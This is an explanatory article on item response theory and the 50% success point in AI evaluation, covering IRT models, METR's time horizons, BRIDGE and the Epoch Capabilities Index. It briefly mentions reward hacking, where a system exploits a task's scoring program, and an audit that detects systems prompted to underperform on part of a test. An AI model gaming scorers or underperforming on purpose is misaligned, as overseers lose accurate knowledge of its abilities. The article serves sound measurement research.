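# Item response curves and the 50% success point in evaluating AI capability

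## What an item response curve is and what its 50% point means

Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of test statistics that uses a record of who passed which questions to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Examiners use it to build and score standardised tests such as the GRE and the SAT. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, with AI systems as the test-takers and a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, as the test. In IRT, a single question or task is called an item. The theory's basic object is the item response curve, which plots the chance of success on one item against the ability of whoever attempts it. In the simpler versions of the theory, an item's difficulty is the ability at which that chance is 50%. Some much-quoted estimates of what AI systems can do are now based on figures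 of the same kind.

Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, worked out much of the statistical groundwork in the early 1950s. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model still in use. Lord and Melvin Novick set out a general framework in 1968, and Allan Birnbaum's two- and three-parameter models appeared with it. These models are still widely used in educational testing, according to *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field.

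Almost fifty years later, researchers applied item response theory to machine learning. After a trial with a single technique, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, tested 128 classifiers (programs that sort data points into categories) from 15 families and treated every data point as an item. Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) returned to the method in a longer article, *Item response theory in AI*. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, used human answers to define the scale. People judged whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, giving nearly a thousand answers for each of 180 pairs. Lalor, Wu and Yu then placed one neural network on that scale.

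### From a table of passes to a curve

Suppose that four AI systems attempt the same six items, which run from easiest to hardest.

| AI system | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 50% |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | 50% |
| C | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 67% |
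| D | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 83% |

A and B have the same average but very different records. A passed only the three easiest items. B failed two items that every other AI system passed, and passed one that every other AI system failed. The average also depends on which items are in the test. Without items 5 and 6, A would score 75% and B would still score 50%.

Rasch's model places AI systems and items on one line. The ability of an AI system, θ, is its position on the line, the difficulty of an item, b, is the item's position, and the chance of success P depends only on the distance between them:

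P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

An AI system with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. Birnbaum's two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes around the 50% point:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 this is Rasch's model again. Other values make the curve flatter or steeper without moving its middle.

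| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| +2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The extra parameter seems necessary for real benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these models to the results of up to 192 AI systems on eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected Rasch's assumption of equal slopes on all eight.

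Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known beforehand, so a fitting program must estimate both. In Birnbaum's procedure, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used, the program starts with rough estimates of ability, such as each test-taker's number of passes. It finds the item parameters that make the observed results most probable, then holds those fixed while it re-estimates the abilities, and repeats the two steps. A common alternative assumes that abilities follow a bell-shaped distribution, averages over that distribution to estimate the item parameters, and only then estimates each test-taker's ability.

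Passing the hardest item does not by itself rank B above A in such a fit. Under Rasch's model, everyone who attempts the same items and passes the same number of them gets the same estimated ability, so A and B come out equal. Under the two-parameter model, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the passed items, so B ranks higher only if the items it passed have steeper curves. This weighting can reverse a ranking based on the number of correct answers. Lalor and colleagues found that some people with more correct answers had lower estimated ability than others with fewer.

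Rasch's model does add a measure of how unusual A's and B's records are. If the six difficulties are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, A's record is about 148 times as probable as B's for any ability the two might share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic of this kind to audit AI systems. They prompted systems to behave with extreme caution on only part of a test. The statistic detected at least 80% of those runs from their improbable pattern of results, but it also flagged one in ten ordinary AI systems.

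### Why difficulty sits at 50%, and when it does not

Rearranging the two-parameter formula gives the logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

When θ equals b, the right-hand side is zero whatever the discrimination, so the odds are even and P is exactly 50%. This follows from how Birnbaum wrote the formula rather than from evidence about items. He could have defined difficulty as the ability that gives an 80% chance of success, which is 1.39/a above b. That is 0.69 units above b for an item with a = 2 and 2.77 units above b for an item with a = 0.5. Two items with the same difficulty can therefore require very different abilities for an 80% chance of success.

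Multiple-choice items break the link between b and 50%, because a test-taker who knows nothing still passes some of the time. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

At θ = b, the fraction is half its maximum, so P is (1 + c)/2. For a four-option item with a floor c of 25%, P is 62.5% at that point, and the curve crosses 50% at a lower ability, 0.69/a below b. For a two-option item, the floor is 50%, so P is 75% at θ = b, and a 50% success rate means pure guessing.

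Fitted floors can also differ greatly from the guessing rate. In a three-category test set, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a data point with a fitted floor of 0.71 and a difficulty of 0.89, so a classifier of ability 0.89 would have an 86% chance of classifying it correctly. Across their datasets, the floors were unrelated to the number of categories, and they concluded that the parameter only gives the curve extra freedom to fit the data.

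The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d, which examiners introduced in 1981 to allow for careless slips by able people. The chance of success at θ = b becomes (c + d)/2. With no floor and a ceiling of 90%, it is 45%. An item with a ceiling below 50% has no 50% point unless its curve runs downwards. On AI benchmarks, a low ceiling is often caused by a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 AI systems on seven benchmarks. Most items had ceilings near 1. Those with wrong answer keys formed a separate group with low ceilings, because stronger AI systems agree with a wrong key less often. To rank items by how likely they were to be mislabelled, Land and Bikel fitted each one twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared the fits. Of the 200 items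 with the strongest evidence for a ceiling of 0, 95% were mislabelled according to reference labels that another AI system had compiled from the verdicts of several strong ones.

The extra parameters were rarely needed in two studies that tested them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight safety benchmarks on which AI systems write free responses, so guessing has little meaning. By one common criterion, adding a floor improved the fit on one benchmark and adding a ceiling improved it on none. By a stricter criterion, neither improved the fit on any benchmark. Lalor and colleagues also tested for guessing, and two parameters adequately described every item they kept. Reading b as the 50% point is sound for data like these, but for a multiple-choice benchmark it depends on which item response model produced the value.

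### Why test designers like items that half the attempts fail

A result is informative about ability when the chance of success changes quickly with ability and the result itself is not too noisy. On the two-parameter curve the slope at any point is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single pass or fail is P(1 − P). The square of the slope divided by the variance is what statisticians call the information of the item:

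I = a²P(1 − P)

In the two-parameter logistic model, an item with discrimination a gives a²P(1 − P) of information about an AI system's ability, where P is the system's chance of passing the item. For a given discrimination, information is largest at P = 50%, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. P(1 − P) drops to 0.09 at 90% and to 0.0099 at 99%, so about 25 items that a system passes 99% of the time measure its ability as precisely as one item that it passes half the time. Because a is squared, an item with a = 2 gives as much information as four items with a = 1 at the same success rate.

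Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, shows that under Rasch's model the standard error of an estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all items. A hundred items at a 50% success rate give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items at 99% give a total of about 1 and a standard error of about 1, which is five times as large. A benchmark that the best AI systems have nearly mastered is therefore poor at telling them apart, and the lab warns that a high reliability coefficient for the benchmark as a whole can conceal this.

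Adaptive tests use the formula to choose items. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of ability and picks the item with the most information at that level. With about ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores on several individual benchmarks at 1 to 3% of the usual cost. When test-takers can pass by guessing, the most informative success rate is higher because some passes are luck. On a four-option item, the ratio of squared slope to variance peaks at a success rate of about 68%.

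So the 50% point is used because it makes measurement efficient. An adaptive test with items of similar discrimination gives both strong and weak test-takers items that each passes about half the time, so a 50% pass rate on such a test doesn't show whether someone did well or badly. Whether an AI system that fails half its attempts at some kind of task is useful depends on how easily someone can check its work and how serious a failure would be, and the formula includes neither. Interpreting a 50% point at difficulty b as "the system can do tasks of difficulty b" therefore adds a standard of adequacy that the statistics do not contain.

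### Assumptions, and a scale without a zero

The models above rely on the assumption that a single ability accounts for the results. That assumption failed badly when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed their eight safety benchmarks together. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between AI systems, and three were needed to explain 77% and fit acceptably. Two of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and abilities on both correlated negatively with ability on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An AI system that refuses everything would do well on the first two and terribly on the third, and a single "safety ability" would hide that difference.

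The models also assume that item curves rise, meaning that more able test-takers are always more likely to succeed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20 of 200 data points, and exactly those 20 items had falling curves, with weak classifiers passing them more often than strong ones. Many ordinary classifiers then received higher ability estimates than an artificial one that always gave the recorded answer, because passing a corrupted item lowered a classifier's estimated ability. Once the researchers removed the 20 items, the artificial classifier ranked first. Such pruning is routine in IRT. Lalor and colleagues kept 124 of their 180 items, discarding those whose curves were too flat or did not rise steadily, along with others that violated the models' assumptions. The ability estimate then applies to a set of items that fits the models better than the published benchmark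 does.

Local independence is the assumption that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, success on one item does not help predict success on another. It lets the fitting program multiply the probabilities of separate results and add up their information. The assumption may fail for groups of similar tasks, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The test-takers should also be independent of one another, which is difficult to achieve with AI systems because they often share training data or derive from the same earlier model. Land and Bikel chose their 114 test-takers so that no two had patterns of correct answers that correlated at 0.8 or more, which removes near-copies but still leaves considerable similarity among the rest.

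Even when every assumption holds, the numbers on the scale are partly a matter of choice. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, because only the difference enters the formula. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also changes no probability. For example, ability 1, difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 give a 73% chance of success, and so do ability 2, difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5. Whoever runs the fit therefore has to pick a zero and a unit. Land and Bikel, like most others, set the average ability of their AI systems to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. Rasch's model fixes the unit by setting the discrimination to 1, so that each step up the scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but its zero is just as arbitrary. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call one AI system "twice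 as able" as another on such a scale.

An ability is therefore a position within a particular population. The neural network that Lalor and colleagues tested correctly labeled 96.5% of the easier pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Its ability on these items was −0.13, slightly below the human workers' average, because nearly everybody found them easy. The difficulties of the items that survived the pruning ran from −3.25 to −1.90. On the harder pairs, in which the second sentence contradicts the first, its accuracy was only 78.9%, but its ability was 1.78, higher than that of 96% of the workers. Ability describes how the network compared with the people who took the same test, so predicting how often it will fail on a given set of items requires its accuracy on them, or its ability together with their difficulties.

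The population of AI systems keeps changing, and adding stronger systems lowers the ability estimates of the others unless the old scale stays fixed. Also, if no system has passed an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to avoid both problems by defining difficulty without reference to any test-taker. His items are sequences to continue. An item's difficulty, in bits, combines the information content of the most economical description found for the pattern with the logarithm of the computation needed to produce the continuation from it. This scale has a true zero and a unit. It also predicted results reasonably well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between bits and success among twelve AI systems, though so far only for puzzles of this type.

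### The item curve and the success curve

An item curve plots the chance of success on one item against the test-taker's ability. It rises from left to right, and its 50% point is a property of the item. One can also plot a single AI system's chance of success against item difficulty. This success curve falls from left to right, and the difficulty at which it crosses 50% is a property of the AI system. Under Rasch's model, P depends only on θ − b, so the two curves are mirror images and the success curve crosses 50% at the AI system's ability. With unequal discriminations, the curves are no longer exact mirror images. Items of the same difficulty then differ in steepness, and the success curve averages over them, so it is not guaranteed to be logistic.

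Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew such curves, which they called "classifier characteristic curves", for nine classifiers on a set of heart-disease records. They sorted the items into six groups of rising difficulty and counted each classifier's successes in each group. The curves crossed, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known cases, was the best on easy and middling items but the second worst on the hardest. A single ability score can't represent this crossing, because in the simple models an AI system that does better at one difficulty does better at all of them.

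Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a larger example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for grading an item's demands from 0 to 5 and above on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 items. To test Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B, they took the roughly 3,800 items on which natural-science knowledge was the dominant demand, calculated the model's average success rate at each level and fitted a logistic curve. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. Because the rubrics set the difficulty levels, this figure doesn't depend on how other AI systems scored.

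The average success rate on those items was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times would bring that average below 40% but leave the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability score of 4.3, unchanged. This is an advantage of the ability score over the average. They also make clear that an ability of 4.3 means the AI system succeeds about half the time at level 4.3, more often at level 3 and less often at level 5, not that it solves everything up to level 4.3.

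When each AI system attempts each item once, the 50% on a success curve is the share of items at that difficulty that the system passes, and the 50% on an item curve is the share of test-takers at that ability who pass the item. Neither is the chance that a particular system will pass a particular item on a new attempt. The same is true when the horizontal axis shows how long a skilled person needs for a task instead of a rubric level, as in the curves from which the evaluation organisation METR obtains its time horizons.

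## How a success curve becomes a headline number

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced its time horizon in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems released since 2019 a set of tasks on which skilled people had been timed. For each system, they fitted a curve of success against the time people took and reported the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This time horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

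Kwa and colleagues fixed the difficulty of each task beforehand, as the logarithm of its human time, whereas an ordinary IRT fit estimates difficulties from the test-takers' results. They estimated only the AI systems' parameters. The resulting horizons are in minutes or hours, so one can be twice as long as another, a comparison that ordinary IRT abilities don't allow. The horizons can't be more accurate than the human times used to set the difficulties.

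### Timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these to measure AI systems from before 2023, which fail at almost anything longer. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. One HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and another is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster (eight hours). The last seven were machine learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

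METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's lead authors estimated that ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer.

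The human time for a task is based only on successful attempts, so a "two-hour task" is one that took about two hours for the people who finished it. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. That is 51%, close to the 50% success rate that defines an AI system's horizon. The lead author defends leaving out the failures because, he says, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He also concedes that the tasks would come out longer if METR treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, and the AI systems' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

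Some tasks have no usable measurement of how long a human takes. In the first suite, researchers estimated the times of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the share with estimated times has grown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks lack valid measurements and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

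### Fitting the curve

Each AI system attempts the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on every task. METR now does six, according to its dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

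The method needs a pass or fail for every run, but some tasks produce a continuous score. For these, METR sets a threshold at the level of human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target that the human professionals also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so many of them would have failed.

A logistic regression then finds the two numbers, h and β, that best fit one AI system's passes and fails:

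P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2 to the power β, so a larger slope β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. This is Birnbaum's two-parameter formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI system instead of by item.

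Similar tasks could dominate such a fit. If a suite contained 16 variants of one data-cleaning problem, an AI system good at that problem would get 16 passes for what is nearly a single skill. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The 16 variants get a weight of a quarter each and together count as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting every family once. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families in the 228-task suite.

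METR calculates the error bars with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of tasks. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits the curve again to the resampled data and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the published interval, which has usually run from about half to about double the central estimate.

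Much of this uncertainty is shared by all the AI systems. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard AI systems find them, and a sample with many easy tasks raises every system's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the trend than about any single horizon. They plotted the logarithm of the horizons against release dates and found that the horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that fitting the success curves does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

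The bootstrap treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler let them vary as well, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. An error that affects all tasks alike could have a larger effect. If METR's professionals were all faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

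### From 50% to 80%

The fitted curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the human time at which the success curve has fallen to that rate. With METR's logistic curve, one can rearrange the formula above to find it. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (h/t) to the power β. Setting P to the desired rate p and solving for t gives

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

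At p = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the result is h. At p = 80%, the bracket equals 0.25. Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about what METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and a slope β of 0.6. Then 1/β is 1.67, and 0.25 to the power 1.67 is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. On the same curve, the system succeeds on 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

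The slope matters a great deal here. All three AI systems in this table have the same headline number:

| Slope β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 121 hours |
| 0.8 | 2.1 hours | 12 hours | 68 hours |
| 1.0 | 3 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The formula gives slopes between about 0.8 and 1 for these ratios. A slope of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

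In every row of the table, the 20% horizon is longer than 12 hours by the same factor as the 80% horizon is shorter. The formula forces this symmetry, whatever the AI system actually did on short and long tasks. METR's lead author warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon, since two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. He points out that an AI system can even get better at long tasks and have its 80% horizon fall. Suppose that a system with h = 12 hours and β = 1 improves only on the longest tasks, and that the new fit gives h = 15 hours and β = 0.7. Its 80% horizon drops from 3 hours to about 2.1, although it does no worse on short tasks. The lead author would prefer a more flexible curve when the benchmark is large enough, but thinks that METR's had too few tasks to support many more parameters.

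This also limits what one can conclude from the similar growth of the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. Under the formula, the two must grow at the same rate if the slope β shows no trend over time. Their agreement is evidence that slopes stayed roughly constant between 2019 and 2025. It is much weaker evidence about how AI systems perform on the tasks they nearly always pass, because results from the whole range of tasks determine the slope.

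METR reports the 50% horizon mostly for practical reasons. It explains on its dashboard that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in parallel. The 50% horizon may well be enough for the paper's purpose. Its lead author considers the important results to be the growth rate and the date at which the trend would reach a month of work, and any threshold would do for those if the slopes hold steady. However, he writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect, and he does not suggest that 50% is adequate for using an AI system.

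### A suite that became too easy

Horizons soon grew past the range that the first suite could measure well. In January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, and it moved its tests to different software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old and new estimates, which are in minutes here, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| AI system | First suite | Enlarged suite |
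|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

A time horizon always depends on the task suite used to measure it. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs, with a smaller contribution from the new software. Each new estimate in the table lies within the old error bars, but the estimates mostly fell for older AI systems and rose for newer ones, which made growth look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for AI systems released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different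 mix of difficulties, and that it had never defined precisely which population of tasks the suite should represent.

The enlarged suite contained 31 tasks with a human time of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. These limitations hardly mattered while horizons were around one hour. But locating the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, including a fair number that the AI system fails. When an AI system passes most of the long tasks, the crossing point depends on a handful of failures, and some of the bootstrap draws leave most of those out. In those draws, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, where there are no data.

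Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is a little under half the estimate, as usual, but the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks involved guesswork, and the suite was nearly saturated.

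On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. METR gave no reason, but it is probably that the suite has too few long tasks and too few measured times for them. The problem affects upper limits most, because when an AI system passes nearly everything in the suite, its horizon is clearly long, but no one can tell from the data whether it is 20 hours or 100.

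METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for publicly available AI systems on skills that matter for AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these skills "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. By the same account, the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

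A work week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the longest horizon METR trusted its old suite to measure. With METR's usual interval, a factor of two in each direction, the range would be 20 to 80 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a little over half the 207 days in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and expected AI systems to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

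Results differed on the open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, the AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no reason to expect one horizon to describe both kinds of work.

### What the number is often taken to mean

Saying that an AI system "can finish tasks that take a week" leaves out the success rate. Many readers will take it to mean that the system can reliably finish any shorter task but no longer one. Even careful organisations write this way. *METR Time Horizons*, a benchmark results page from the research group Epoch AI, describes the horizon as based on the "longest task that the model can complete", though it correctly explains the 50% crossing a few lines later.

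The longest task that an AI system has completed is usually well above its horizon. When o3's horizon was 110 minutes, it had succeeded at several tasks longer than four hours. AI systems also fail at tasks well below their horizons. The system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would fail about 18% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 15-minute tasks. METR's repeated runs include many tasks that a given AI system always passes or always fails, so 50% is not the system's chance of success on each task near the horizon.

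The hours in a time horizon are the time a task takes a person, and they measure how difficult the task is. Some people misread them as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. On tasks that they complete, AI systems are typically several times faster than people, so a system may spend much less than two hours on a task at a two-hour horizon. An AI system can also work for days without having a long horizon. METR gives the example of a list of 1,000 mathematics problems that take a person one hour each. METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the list among themselves. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another, as when each fix to a complex program exposes the next bug.

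METR's human times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer or a new hire would be. Equating an eight-hour horizon with a day of an experienced employee's work is therefore a misreading, and the most consequential one. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and the regular maintainers fix a small set of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI systems succeeded on these issues as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held elsewhere, an AI system with an eight-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing jobs that take an experienced maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

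Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's lead author reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI systems processed images poorly. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. METR left both out of its tasks to be fair to people and AI systems.

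Even within software, the horizon does not translate directly into labour saved. The lead author argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and need more human work each time. Estimating the saving would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and finishing the job themselves, none of which is included in h or β.

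### Two scales built differently

METR can express ability in hours because it paid people to do the tasks. Few benchmarks include human completion times. The Epoch Capabilities Index and a method called BRIDGE start from AI results alone, and their 50% points mean different things.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. It treats each benchmark as one item with its own difficulty and uses a score between 0 and 100% for each item, whereas METR records a pass or a fail for each task. An AI system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, so the 50% point means half marks on a whole benchmark. A system could get this score by always solving the easier half of the questions and never the harder half, or by having an even chance on every question, and the index would give it the same value in both cases. METR's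 figure also averages over tasks, but only over tasks that take humans a similar amount of time.

Treating benchmarks as items lets Epoch AI use published scores from very different tests and compare AI systems that never took the same tests. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as a trade-off, because the index has no external unit and is harder to interpret than a number of hours. From a five-point difference on the index, a reader can learn which AI system is ahead and how large the gap is relative to others on the same scale, but not what the better system can do.

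In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) start from AI results and add human time afterwards. They gathered pass and fail results for many AI systems on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, which cover repairs to open-source software, machine learning competitions, professional work in 44 occupations and cybersecurity challenges. About half of the possible pairs of AI system and task had a result. They fitted Birnbaum's two-parameter model to these results. Then, using the METR tasks, which have human times, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of human time to estimated difficulty. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. They can use this line to convert the difficulty of any other task into hours, and the ability of any AI system into a 50% horizon.

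The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. The conversion is still rough for single tasks. If human times typically differed from their average by a factor of ten, the remaining 19% of the variation would leave a typical error of a factor of about 2.7. METR's tasks also range from one second to many hours, and a straight line can fit well over such a wide range even if it is a poor guide to whether a two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task.

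Liu and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best AI systems doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend. It is partly independent, because the ability estimates draw on four benchmarks that METR did not use and the conversion to hours needs no new human timing. But all the hours in BRIDGE come from METR's human times, so if METR's estimates for long tasks were systematically too high or too low, BRIDGE's would be too.

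In BRIDGE, each task has its own slope, so an AI system's ability alone does not determine a single horizon for success rates other than 50%. To find an 80% horizon, Liu and colleagues have to look for tasks whose difficulty and slope together give an 80% chance of success.

BRIDGE also uses a 50% threshold at an earlier step. Its two-parameter model takes one result for each pair of AI system and task, but METR's data contain about eight runs per pair. Liu and colleagues count a pair as a success if the AI system passed at least half of the runs. Passing four runs out of eight therefore counts the same as passing all eight, and passing three counts the same as passing none. On METR's tasks, the 50% point in BRIDGE is thus the difficulty at which an AI system has an even chance of passing at least half of its runs.

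## Repeated runs of the same task

An AI system with a two-hour horizon could have an even chance on every two-hour task, or it could always pass half of them and never pass the others. The 50% point doesn't distinguish between these cases. Liu and colleagues discarded information that would help do so when they counted four passes out of eight as a success.

Suppose two systems each attempt every two-hour task eight times. The all-or-nothing system always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. The coin-flip system has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, so its chance of failing all eight attempts at a task is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. On average, it passes 99.6% of the tasks at least once but only 0.4% of them every time. METR's method gives both systems the same curve because the regression treats every run as a separate result. Among tasks with the same human time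 and weight, only the total number of passes affects the curve's parameters, h and β.

The two systems are equally likely to succeed on a single attempt at a new two-hour task. After one success, the all-or-nothing system is certain to pass the same task again, while the coin-flip system still has a 50% chance. After a failure, retrying can help only with the coin-flip system, and only if someone can recognise a correct result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, makes a related point about maintenance. Developers can work on a fixed, identifiable set of failures, but they have no such target if the failures fall on different tasks in each run.

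### Most sets of runs are unanimous

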